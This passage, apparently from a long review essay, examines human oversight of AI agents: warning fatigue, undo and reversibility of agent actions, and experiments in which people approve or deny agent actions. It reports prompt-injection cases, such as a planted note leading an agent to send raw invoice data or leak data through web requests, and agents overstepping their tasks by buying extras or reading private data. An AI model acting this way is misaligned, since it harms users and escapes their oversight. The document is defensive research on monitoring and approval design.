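Earlier laboratory studies of a similar Firefox certificate warning found that 55% to 80% of people clicked through the warning. Akhawe and Felt attribute part of the difference to the laboratory setting. In one of those studies, 46% of participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task.

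Google later redesigned Chrome's certificate warning to steer people toward the safe choice, and after the release the share who turned back rose from 37% to 62%. A rise like this may only mean that people had become more inclined to refuse. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) describes an earlier set of redesigned warnings that improved people's responses but didn't help them distinguish high-risk from low-risk situations. Steering people away makes sense when nearly every warning is correct. If an agent's permission prompts steered people toward refusing, most of the actions they refused would be safe.

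### Changing how a warning looks

Anthony Vance, a professor at Brigham Young University, and colleagues including Anderson studied habituation with brain imaging and field experiments. In a 2017 talk reported by CIO (2017), Vance said that small but noticeable changes to a warning make it harder to ignore. According to Pindrop, a security company, he also said that people's attention to a warning drops every time they see it. He experimented with warnings that moved or zoomed. These summaries support the direction of the effect, but not its size or duration.

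Bravo-Lillo and colleagues describe an older experiment by Kim and Wogalter in which people became more alert when a warning had a new design, but became habituated again when the old design returned. A different look for dangerous actions might therefore stand out only as long as it stays rare. If every prompt from an agent looked different, users might notice each one and still learn that nearly all of them are harmless.

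Vance also worked with Chrome engineers on the timing of messages. People were less likely to ignore a message that appeared at a convenient moment, such as after a video or while a page was loading. Similarly, Pu and colleagues found that programmers engaged more with an assistant at natural breaks in their work. Better timing makes it easier to pay attention, but a well-timed prompt can still become routine.

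### Making people attend to the key detail

Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tried to make people look at the part of a dialog that mattered. Participants recruited online thought they were reviewing games on other companies' websites. One site secretly belonged to the researchers and asked participants to install software that appeared to come from Microsoft. In the suspicious version, the publisher's name was "Miicr0s0ft".

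One version of the dialog blocked the Install button until the participant moved the mouse across the publisher's name. Another blocked it until they retyped the name, with pasting disabled. A third blocked it for four seconds while the name gradually appeared. Participants could refuse at any time without doing any of this, so only the risky choice took extra effort.

The better designs reduced the share of people who chose the less safe option by up to half. Effects were similar in size in a second experiment, which had a smaller sample and used a program that requested access to all the user's files. In a third, people first responded to the same dialog many times while the highlighted field contained nothing useful. When essential information first appeared there, people who saw the better designs were two to three times as likely to notice it as people who saw an ordinary dialog.

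Everyone in the third experiment had seen the dialog many times, so it couldn't show how much attention people had lost. *Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014) repeated the experiment and added groups that had seen the dialog less often. With an ordinary dialog, more repetition cut the share of people who responded to the change to about a third. Designs that delayed the click helped, but some became less effective with repetition. The two designs that forced people to interact with the field itself showed no such decline.

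This is the best evidence that a design can resist habituation, and it suggests that the type of obstacle matters. An additional Confirm button requires only another click, which the Firefox data suggest most people will make. A user has to read a recipient's address to retype it. The gain lasted through repetition within an experiment, but users of an agent may see the same dialog for months.

The habituation experiments also measured whether people noticed a change, which is easier than judging whether an action is harmful. In the version in Bravo-Lillo's 2014 thesis, *Improving Computer Security Dialogs*, the new text was simply an instruction to click No. A user who carefully retypes Dana's address may still not know that it belongs to a different Dana from the one they meant.

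### Applying the results to permission prompts

Browser warnings are much rarer than coding agents' permission prompts. In Akhawe and Felt's data, Chrome installations that showed any certificate warnings averaged about 3.7 of them in five weeks, and those that showed any malware warnings averaged about 2.8. A coding agent can produce dozens of prompts while carrying out a single request.

Malware warnings and permission prompts also appear for different reasons. A browser shows a malware warning because the site is on a list of dangerous sites, while a harness usually shows a permission prompt because the action belongs to a category, such as sending mail or running a command, and most of those actions are fine. The high catch rates for malware warnings are therefore weak evidence about permission prompts. Android's permission list is a closer comparison because it appeared for nearly every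 app, and most users ignored it.

Agents' permission requests are also harder to judge. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out that the Android studies concerned access to protected resources, while a coding agent may need approval to run a command it has just chosen. The user has to work out what the command will do and whether it fits the task. Salerno and colleagues also warn that repeated approvals of an action may reflect fatigue, so a tool shouldn't treat them as evidence that the user wants a standing rule allowing it.

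The prompt may not contain the evidence a user needs. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A malicious note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file, and some steps later the agent asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary. Making the user retype the recipient or the file name would ensure that they had read the prompt, but it wouldn't show them what the file contains.

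Forced attention is therefore most useful when an action is rare and hard to undo, and the user can recognize a mistake from one visible detail. Sending money to a new account is a good candidate if the user has the correct account number from another source. Retyping something for every routine command would take far more time than clicking Allow, and some users already switch prompts off.

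## Technical tests of whether an agent's actions can be undone

If people approve prompts without reading them, a designer can instead let the agent act and give the user a way to reverse its mistakes, provided the reversal works.

### Undo in interface research

*User Recovery and Reversal in Interactive Systems* (Archer, Conway and Schneider, 1984) presents a model that *Reflections on Undo* counts among the most influential accounts of undo. The model has three lists of commands: those the user has entered, those currently in effect, and those waiting to run, including any the user has undone. Undo moves a command from the second list to the third, and redo moves it back.

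Early models like this one assumed a single user. In *Giving undo attention*, Abowd and Dix (1992) studied editors in which several people work on one document, and came to see undo as something a user intends rather than a command the system provides. Dix explains why the difference matters in *Moving Between Contexts*, using an example in which Alison changes a document, Brian makes another change, and Alison then presses undo. *Global* undo reverses Brian's change because it came last, while *local* undo reverses Alison's own last change, which is normally what she wants. The same problem arises when a user and an agent work on the same files.

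Local undo has a clear meaning only if the two changes commute, so that the result is the same in either order. With $s_0$ for the original document, $a$ for Alison's change and $b$ for Brian's, the condition is

$$\text{doit}(a, \text{doit}(b, s_0)) = \text{doit}(b, \text{doit}(a, s_0))$$

The software can then treat Alison's change as if it had come last and remove it. The order of changes to two different shapes in a drawing doesn't matter. Text is harder, because an insertion moves everything after it. In Dix's example, Alison inserts "beautiful" after character 24 and Brian then inserts "adorable" after character 10. If the software applies these in reverse order, "beautiful" lands in the middle of Brian's name unless the software moves Alison's insertion to character 32. Some changes can't be reordered because one depends on the other. If an agent writes a sentence and the user then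 corrects a word in it, removing the agent's sentence also removes the correction.

### Undo instead of a warning

In *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo*, published in A List Apart, the designer Aza Raskin argued that software should offer undo instead of a warning, because people who have clicked OK many times will click it again before thinking about the question. He doubted that a more demanding warning would help, because people who must type a name to confirm a deletion concentrate on the typing. In later experiments by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, however, retyping a detail did at least make people notice it. Raskin preferred Gmail's approach, which moves a deleted message to the trash immediately and offers an undo link.

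In Raskin's examples, people delete their own work and often realize the mistake a moment later. An agent's user may not know that anything was deleted. Undo is useful only if the user knows about the mistake and the system can reverse it (Thimbleby, 1991). The user also has to find out before the trash is emptied or someone relies on the wrong version. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) examined public reports of file damage. Users noticed the harm late or never in about 18% of the reports where this could be determined.

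Undo may also make people less careful. Dix, Mancini and Levialdi (1996), in *Alas I am Undone*, argue that if undo works 99% of the time, users will take more risks and make some irreversible mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. Their example is Microsoft Word 5.1, where someone who deleted text and then switched to the outline view could no longer undo the deletion. Word 6 fixed this and allowed up to 100 steps of undo, but a user who undid all 100 and then accidentally touched the space bar could not redo any of them. Dix and colleagues argue from examples and did not measure whether people take more risks.

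### When exact restoration is possible

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for restoring a state exactly. First, the system must have a full record of the earlier state. Second, whoever restores it must have the authority to write it back without anyone else's help. An activity log might show a setting's old value, for example, but a user without permission to change the setting can't restore it. Third, no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change.

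In the inbox example, archiving a newsletter meets all three requirements. The email to Dana fails the third requirement as soon as it arrives, even if the user keeps a copy and the mail system can delete her copy.

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes. The examples below come from their tests of tools for databases and Git, a program that stores successive versions of files.

| Class | Definition | Example | Suggested policy |
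|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Reading rows from a database | Act |
| R1, restorable | Meets all three requirements | Saving a new version in Git | Act, then tell the user |
| R2, compensable | A further action leads to an acceptable state at a limited, known cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort, or the action changes who has access | Clearing the list of changes chosen for the next Git version | Ask every time |
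| R4, irreversible | Disclosure, permanent destruction or another effect that nothing can recall or make good | Changing database rows with no saved copy | Act only with explicit authorization |

Creating a table is compensable but not fully reversible, because deleting the table can leave something behind. In one test, deleting a table with automatic numbering left an empty internal table in the database.

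The class of an action also depends on what the surrounding system saves. The database tool makes its changes permanent before it returns a result, so a later rollback command has nothing to cancel. When the researchers saved the old values first, they could restore them. Their software therefore lets an organization lower an action's class if it first confirms that it has saved a copy. The software never allows this for disclosure.

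Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort actions into four classes and count a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction, whereas Waghmare and Sufi count the intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible. A correction may be enough if the email gave the wrong time for a meeting, but not if it contained everyone's salaries. An email tool therefore shouldn't have a fixed class unless that class is the strictest. *POLAR* (2026) treats reversibility as a matter of degree and gives it a score that accounts for the cost of reversal and the side effects.

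### Classifying 536 tools

Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside software. They put 333 in the no-effect class and 115 in the irreversible class, which is 57% of the 203 tools that change anything. These figures count the available tools, not how often agents use them. An agent might edit files hundreds of times and never make a payment.

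The labels are drafts written with AI assistance. To check them, Sufi reviewed 150 tools and rated 148, mostly by approving batches of ratings that an AI system had proposed. Only 75 ratings matched the registry, while 67 were higher and six were lower. The sample deliberately included many tools from the rarer classes, and weighting each class by its size would raise the match to about 74%.

The disagreements were concentrated in the classes where the label matters most. Sufi's ratings matched the registry's for 28 of the 34 no-effect tools and 30 of the 34 irreversible ones in the sample. But Sufi kept the registry's rating for only one of the 31 tools it called restorable, and moved the other 30 to a class in which the agent should normally ask first. One source of disagreement was whether to count incidental notifications as disclosure. For example, a change to a shared calendar is easy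 to reverse, but the calendar may already have emailed everyone invited.

The review can't establish which labels are right, since one coauthor approved suggestions from an AI system. But it suggests that a designer shouldn't remove prompts just because a tool is listed as restorable.

Toolmakers can also attach their own hints to tools, such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi converted these hints into classes and found that 118 of 481 comparable tools got a different class from the one in the registry. Under the hints, 20 tools would have run without a prompt where the registry required one, and 41 would have needed a prompt where the registry did not require one. The hints also cannot mark an action as compensable.

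### Reversibility and the number of prompts

In a test by Waghmare and Sufi, requiring approval only for hard-to-reverse actions would not have reduced the number of prompts. They applied different approval rules to recordings of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, doing benchmark tasks, and counted the prompts each rule would have produced. On 1,209 harmless runs, their reversibility rule would have produced 1,904 prompts, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule that requires approval before any action that changes something.

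Simulated customer service for airlines, shops and phone companies accounted for 1,819 of the 1,904 prompts, and the two rules produced the same number of prompts there. Presumably almost every change to a booking or an order fell into a class that requires asking. A coding agent that mostly edits private files would probably benefit more.

The reversibility rule did better on attacks. In 29 runs where an attack had succeeded and the researchers could identify the harmful action, it would have triggered a prompt for all 29 actions, compared with 18 for the simpler rule. All 11 additional cases depended on treating web requests as possible leaks, since an agent can send stolen data to an attacker inside a web address. A third rule, which triggered prompts only for high-severity actions, produced 1,087 prompts on the harmless runs but covered only nine attacks. Nobody answered these prompts,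 so the results show when a person could have refused an action, but not how often they would have.

### When undo erases someone else's work

Waghmare and Sufi also tried to reverse actual changes. For files, they compared restoring a saved copy, restoring it only if nobody had edited the file since, and merging, which is meant to remove the agent's edit while keeping later ones. They tested each method on four versions of a text file, and the results were the same for all four versions.

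| Method | No later edit | Later edit to another paragraph | Later edit to the same line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the saved copy | Restored | Later work erased | Later work erased |
| Restore only if unchanged | Restored | Left for a person | Left for a person |
| Merge | Restored | Agent's edit removed, later work kept | Left for a person |

The Git tests included an example of Alison's problem. An agent saved a version, and then another contributor saved one. The usual command to go back one version removed the contributor's version from the current history instead of the agent's, although the contributor's file was still on disk. Checking first whether the latest version was the agent's prevented this.

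In the database test, the agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its earlier state but also destroyed the row. This would have passed a test that only compared the database before and after, so Waghmare and Sufi want tests to check separately whether later work survives.

They also closed browser tabs containing unsaved text. Reopening the tab recovered text from a plain text box in the tested versions of Chrome and Firefox but not in Safari. None of the three recovered text from a rich-text editor. Whether a user loses unsaved text when an agent closes a tab may therefore depend on the browser and the website.

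The researchers chose these cases to probe particular claims, so the failures don't show how often undo goes wrong in practice. They also tested later edits only one after another, not edits made during restoration.

Brown and Patterson (2003) built an older system, described in *Undo for Operators*, that restored later work by replaying it. It was an email server that administrators could rewind to a point before a mistake. After the administrator fixed the cause, the server replayed the deliveries and user actions it had recorded since that point. It recorded what users had asked for, such as deleting a particular message, so that it could carry out the request on the repaired system. But if the repair changed the spam filter, a message that someone had already read might disappear. The server therefore had to detect changes to anything users had seen and compensate for them.

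### Rewinding an agent's memory

Agent developers often use checkpoints, which are saved states the agent can return to. A checkpoint may contain only the agent's *context*, the text the model works from, such as the request and earlier tool results. Restoring the context is easy because it only requires deleting the text added since the checkpoint, but this doesn't undo actions such as sending an email.

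Restoring a checkpoint can even make matters worse. If an agent makes a payment and then returns to a checkpoint from before it, the restored context contains no sign of the payment, so the agent may pay again. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), several works from 2026 show that restoring a checkpoint can repeat outside actions unless the system records which ones have already taken effect.

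*ACRFence* (2026) describes such a record, kept outside the agent's context. When a restored agent tries an irreversible action again, a language model compares the new call with the log. If the recipient and amount are the same, the system returns the old response without paying again. If the recipient is different, it blocks the call, shows the earlier record and requires the agent to start an explicitly separate branch. The protection depends on the model distinguishing a repeated payment from a new one.

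The checkpoints in *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) save an agent's context and working folder together, so that the agent's record matches its files after a rewind. The agent also receives a summary of the failed attempt. On 82 engineering tasks, agents that could rewind finished more than agents that carried on, started over or had a safety reviewer, with both models in the comparison. The system can't undo network requests or changes in outside services.

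For those, some designs rely on compensation. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a system called Planarian, which saves local files and records an offsetting action for each remote change, such as canceling a hotel booking. The offsetting action can also fail, for instance if the hotel refuses the cancellation.

Zhai and colleagues conclude that the reversibility of an agent's actions limits its flexibility. Their proof follows almost directly from their definitions, but the practical point is useful. Better planning can't unsend an email, though a better mail tool might delay sending it. In an experiment with simulated tools, they also tested what an agent should do when the user changes the request partway through. Going back to just before the first action that conflicted with the new request gave about the same quality as starting over, with 14.6 times fewer wasted steps.

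Most agent research still pays little attention to any of this. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions, calls rollback the rarest capability.

### Holding changes until the user accepts them

Staging avoids some of these problems by keeping an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. A reader commenting on Raskin's article suggested something similar for websites, with changes collected like items in a shopping basket and applied at checkout.

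Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem that holds a coding agent's changes for the user to review. (The name refers to "YOLO mode", in which an agent runs without asking permission.) A filesystem is the part of an operating system that stores and finds files, and YoloFS sits between the agent and the user's existing files. When the agent edits a file, YoloFS makes a copy and directs the agent's programs to it, so the agent sees its own edits but the original doesn't change. A journal records every edit, deletion and renaming. At the end, the user sees the overall changes and accepts or discards them, which the agent can't do itself.

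YoloFS also takes a snapshot after every command and shows the agent which files the command changed. The agent can return to any snapshot, and the abandoned changes stay in the journal in case going back was a mistake. This avoids the problem Dix and colleagues found in Word 6.

Reading a password file can't be undone, so YoloFS pauses the program before the read and asks the user about that particular file. The user learns more from this than from a prompt that shows only an ordinary build command when the harmful read is hidden in one of its scripts. If the user doesn't answer in time, the program can't read the file.

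Existing tools only partly solve the problem of undoing an agent's changes. Git doesn't track files outside the project or files the user has told it to ignore, and an agent can delete the folder containing Git's history. Rolling back a whole disk may discard the user's unrelated changes. Union filesystems, which place a writable layer over the original files, combine all of an agent's changes in that layer. Undoing a single command therefore requires a new layer for each command, which slows file access.

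To test YoloFS, Zhong and colleagues created 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as when a formatting tool deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, failed 10 of the 11 tasks and asked the user about the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In one case, it saw that a code style checker had deleted two files, found this unusual and reversed the change.

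In the other three tasks, the agent accepted the damage because it looked like part of the job. One script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, which the agent took for normal deployment. The changes were still staged, so a user could have rejected them, but the test had no human participants. A user would also have the most trouble noticing the damage in these three tasks. The projects had at most 41 lines of code, and a missing file would be harder to spot in a long list of changes.

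On 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code had to wait for the user an average of 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it, and succeeded about equally often either way. OpenAI's Codex, which runs commands in a restricted environment and asks the user when a command needs to go outside it, also averaged 0.4. These counts leave out the user's final review, and staging reduces interruptions partly by moving checking to that review.

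### Which prompts undo can replace

Undo is a good substitute for a confirmation prompt when a change is private, the system has saved the earlier state, and the user can restore it without losing later work. Editing local files and archiving mail can both meet these conditions. When an action is easy to reverse, asking first is worthwhile in fewer cases, as the calculation based on Horvitz's framework showed. But the user still needs to see what changed, and a list that puts deletions and changes outside the project first would make damage easier to find than the agent's closing message does.

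Disclosures, payments and messages need a check beforehand. A refund depends on the recipient or the bank, and nobody can make a reader forget a message. The agent can still prepare a draft or a payment form and ask only before sending it. A short delay before sending can also help, but only if the user is there to cancel.

Saved copies also have to last until the user is likely to notice a mistake. A trash folder that empties after 30 days protects a file the user needs next week, but not tax records they open once a year.

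## Experiments in which people approve or deny an agent's actions

A person answering a permission prompt is often the last safeguard against an action that can't be undone. In three experiments from 2026, researchers planted harmful or unauthorized actions among ordinary ones. People refused between 13.6% and 75.8% of the planted actions, depending on what the prompt showed and what else they were doing.

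### One dangerous command in a coding session

For a coding study that Anthropic published in August 2026, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which did not run either way.

The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. It approved six that the testers had blocked.

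These figures imply that the reviewer let 116 commands through and that the testers caught only six of them. Adding a tester after the reviewer would therefore have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Someone who sees only a few doubtful actions might check them more carefully than these testers did, but the experiment didn't test this.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to show it. If people who click quickly were more likely to have passed 50 prompts before seeing it, part of the drop may be due to differences between testers rather than how long they had been working.

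Because each person did only one trial, the experiment also can't show whether some people are consistently careful. One tester in seven may read every prompt and would catch nearly everything, in which case a company could leave reviewing to its careful employees. Or every tester may read about one prompt in seven, and the company would have to change the prompts or reduce their number.

The testers had nothing at stake, and Anthropic sells the product whose reviewer did better. Anthropic also gives no false refusal rate for either side in this test, though those rates probably wouldn't change which side did better. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by the company's staff. If the same rate held here, the reviewer's sensitivity $d'$ would be about 3.9. With a catch rate of 13.6%,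 the testers could match that only by refusing fewer than one harmless prompt in a million.

The size of the reviewer's advantage is less certain, because it has more trouble with actions that are less obviously wrong. The earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far, but with so small a sample, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to clean up a set of code changes doesn't authorize overwriting the project's shared history. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review of high-stakes systems with the reviewer. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the reviewer on deliberately ambiguous requests and found that it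 missed some actions that exceeded the agent's permissions.

Simon Willison, a software developer, agreed that asking people to approve every few steps doesn't work, but he wanted more independent evidence about attacks. His example was a software package whose instructions tell the agent to run a command before the tests. The command is supposed to download some files but actually steals data. He couldn't see how the reviewer would stop this. A person who saw the command in an approval prompt would probably do no better.

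### Everyday overreach and standing rules

An agent that oversteps its authority can look helpful. Ting Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested whether 113 people who didn't work in software would stop such an agent. They supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions, in which it sorted an inbox, got them to the airport and finished their trip plans. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including any recipient or amount.

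Eleven of the actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven were overreach. In some, the assistant did something nobody had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass. In others, it read data the task didn't require, such as bank transactions.

One group of 34 people allowed or denied each action. A second group of 44 had an automated reviewer that let eight actions run and asked them about the other ten. The remaining 35 first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

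The table shows how often people approved each overreach action when asked. The last column includes only participants whose rule for that category was "ask".

| Overreach action | Asked about every action | Automated reviewer | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
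| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and refused 5.9% of the necessary actions. The group with the automated reviewer blocked 53.9% of the overreach, and the group with its own rules blocked 39.6%. After statistical adjustment, the rules group blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than the group that decided on every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It also blocked 14.5 points less than the reviewer group, but this difference was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

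The rules gave little protection because most of them postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. As a result, participants were asked about 199 of the 245 overreach actions in this group, and they approved 133 of them (66.8%). Of the other 46, the "never" rules blocked 31 and the "allow" rules allowed 15.

Some cautious participants had chosen "never", so the people who saw these prompts may have been more permissive than average. That could help explain the high approval rate, but not the group's low catch rate, because the catch rate already counts everything the "never" rules blocked. Yan can't say why people with rules approved more. They may have felt that they had already been careful by choosing "ask", or they may have taken the prompt as a sign that the assistant was respecting their wishes.

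"Ask" was an understandable choice for spending, sending and deleting, because each included both necessary actions and overreach. A ban on spending would have blocked the ride to the airport. Both private-data actions were overreach, so a "never" rule there would not have blocked anything necessary. But participants couldn't know this when they wrote their rules, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask".

Overreach is also sometimes welcome. Nearly everyone approved the call to the airport, and many presumably thought it was a good idea. Without that call, the catch rate of the group that decided on everything rises from 59.6% to about 68%. But participants also approved things they had earlier rejected. Before the simulated day, they had said whether an assistant should do certain things automatically, only after asking, or never. In the rules group, 56 overreach prompts concerned something the participant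 had said the assistant should never do, and participants approved 24 of these.

The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to an average of 10.9 but didn't reliably save time, because participants had to write them first. They might save time over months of use. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, and those with rules felt no less so, although they allowed more overreach.

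Yan assigned only the first participants at random, then put all later recruits in the rules group to make it larger. Among the randomly assigned participants, the rules group blocked 25.0 points less overreach than the group that decided on everything. This estimate is less precise (9.8 to 40.2) because only 16 of them were in the rules group.

The reviewer group also shows what can happen when a model refers its doubts to a person. The model referred all seven overreach actions to participants, along with three of the eleven necessary ones. If it had simply blocked these ten actions, it would have stopped all the overreach but also 27% of the necessary work. Because it asked, 96.9% of the necessary actions went ahead, but so did 46.1% of the overreach. (The model made only one decision for each of the 18 actions, so its perfect score says little about its general accuracy.)

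### Putting the evidence in the prompt

Yan's participants could judge each action from the prompt and the assigned task. In November 2026, Hossain and colleagues tested harder cases, such as the auditor and the invoice file, where an action looks harmless unless the user knows the earlier steps.

Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, six of which violated the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces:

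- The *bare prompt* gave a short description of the action.
- The *detailed prompt* added the exact contents of the tool call, such as the file and recipient.
- The *full log* added the user's original instructions and every earlier step in order.
- The *consent ledger* contained the same facts as the full log, but it also stated the combined effect of the action and the earlier steps, and highlighted the log entries that supported this statement.

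In the auditor example, the ledger showed that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows. The entry was not marked as a violation, so the volunteer still had to compare it with the instructions.

The last two columns of the table give sensitivity ($d'$) and the criterion ($c$), calculated from each group's combined decisions. These values are rough because people and scenarios differed within each group.

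| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests refused | Median time | Workload score | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s | 27.3 | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Detailed prompt | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Consent ledger | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 s | 43.0 | 1.77 | 0.19 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organizing that information into a ledger reduced unsafe approvals by another 7.9 points after adjustment, but the 95% credible interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Only 20 people used each interface, and the ledger may have made no difference to approvals. The ledger saved about five seconds per decision compared with the log.

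Participants with more information were more willing to refuse, and they also seem to have been better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones. With the bare prompt, they caught 45% of unsafe requests and wrongly refused 8% of safe ones. With the ledger, those figures were 76% and 14%. If the ledger had only made them more willing to refuse, they would have caught fewer unsafe requests (about 67%) and wrongly refused more safe ones (about 21%).

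These gains would be harder to justify in ordinary use, where unsafe requests are rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 requests were unsafe and people behaved as they did in the experiment. With the ledger, people would refuse about three more unsafe requests than with the bare prompt, but they would also refuse about 58 more safe ones and take 4.7 hours longer to decide. That could be worthwhile for large payments but not for routine file edits. People would probably also refuse less often once they learned that unsafe requests were rare, which would reduce both correct and false refusals.

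The ledger didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of earlier steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 of these unsafe requests whether they saw the ledger or the log. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain such a chain, and that a diagram might work better.

The experiment also assumed that the ledger's statements were correct, but in actual use a monitoring program would have to work out the consequences. In a separate test, the monitor detected 107 of 120 violations and raised false alerts on 5 of 120 harmless actions. A statement that omits a violation might reassure people into approving the action, just as the students in Skitka's experiment followed wrong instructions from an aid. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing this with deliberately wrong statements.

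They also tried letting the monitor block actions without asking anyone. For one agent, this reduced successful attacks from 52 to 6 in 120 runs, while completed harmless tasks fell only from 104 to 100 out of 120. The test used scripted scenarios, small models and complete records of the agent's actions. When records were incomplete and the monitor blocked whatever it couldn't judge, the agent completed only 76.7% of the harmless tasks.

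### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

Sometimes the website misleads the agent. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied designs that manipulate users, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing their data. They built 16 websites, each with one such design. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks and watched recordings of OpenAI's web agent, Operator, doing the other eight. Participants could pause a recording, let it continue if they approved, or skip the task if they objected.

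Tang and colleagues write that oversight helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their table shows an improvement in 10, no change in four and a decline in two. Participants avoided the ticked box in 80% of cases when watching the agent, compared with 33% when working alone. But when a site misled people into thinking they had to register, participants avoided the trick less often when watching the agent (25%) than when working alone (40%). Each percentage comes from only about 11 people.

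The agent itself may account for much of the improvement. When Tang and colleagues tested Operator without an overseer, it avoided 11 of the 16 designs and stopped to ask the user about the other five. People fell for those same five designs most often, both when working alone and when watching the agent. Stopping to ask therefore gave limited protection, because the agent left the decision to people who were likely to be misled.

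Watching the agent also narrowed people's attention. Several participants looked only at the product or browser tab the agent had chosen, and one said they "did not even see other ones." The interface showed the agent's plan in one panel and its live actions in another, and eight participants described switching between them. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had chosen something. Participants often stopped a task because the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. This meant they could avoid a manipulative design without noticing it.

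Participants almost always examined the agent's action when the agent explicitly asked for confirmation, for example before placing an order. This result is far more encouraging than that of the coding experiment, but each person oversaw only eight short tasks and saw few such requests.

### Why the catch rates differ

The three approval experiments differ in several ways at once, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of any one difference.

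| | Anthropic | Yan | Hossain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 13.6% | 59.6% when deciding on every action | 45.0% with the bare prompt, 75.8% with the ledger |
| Harmful or unauthorized actions | 1 per session | 7 of 18 | 6 of 12 |
| Prompts per person | More than 50 in some sessions | 18 when deciding on every action | 12 |
| What the prompt showed | A command | A plain-language description | From a short description to the full history |
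| Participant's main job | Coding | Supervising the assistant | Reviewing requests |

Rarity is one likely cause, as it was in the baggage-screening experiment. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analyzed an experiment in which students sorted images of blood cells. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of those images, although they knew how common they were. Taking a majority vote of seven students made this worse, because a majority usually misses what most individuals miss. If the same applies to permission prompts, requiring several people to agree before refusing an action would be a poor remedy.

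In a field experiment on a medical labeling platform, workers missed fewer cancerous cells when these made up 50% of the practice images, which came with feedback, instead of 20%. The share in the real images stayed at 20%. Designers of permission prompts could try a training session with a higher share of requests that should be refused, and tell people immediately when they approve one.

The rarity of dangerous commands within a session doesn't fully explain why Anthropic's testers caught so few. Testers who saw the dangerous command early had seen fewer harmless prompts, but they still caught it only about 17% of the time. They may have learned before the study that prompts are almost always harmless. In Yan's experiment, seven of the ten prompts shown to the reviewer group were for overreach, compared with seven of 18 in the group that decided on everything, but the reviewer group didn't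 block more of it. Once bad actions are fairly common, making them more common may not help people catch them.

The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% to 5% over the session, so session length seems to matter. But even the early rate was well below the 45% that Hossain and colleagues found with a bare prompt, so session length can't explain most of the difference between the two results.

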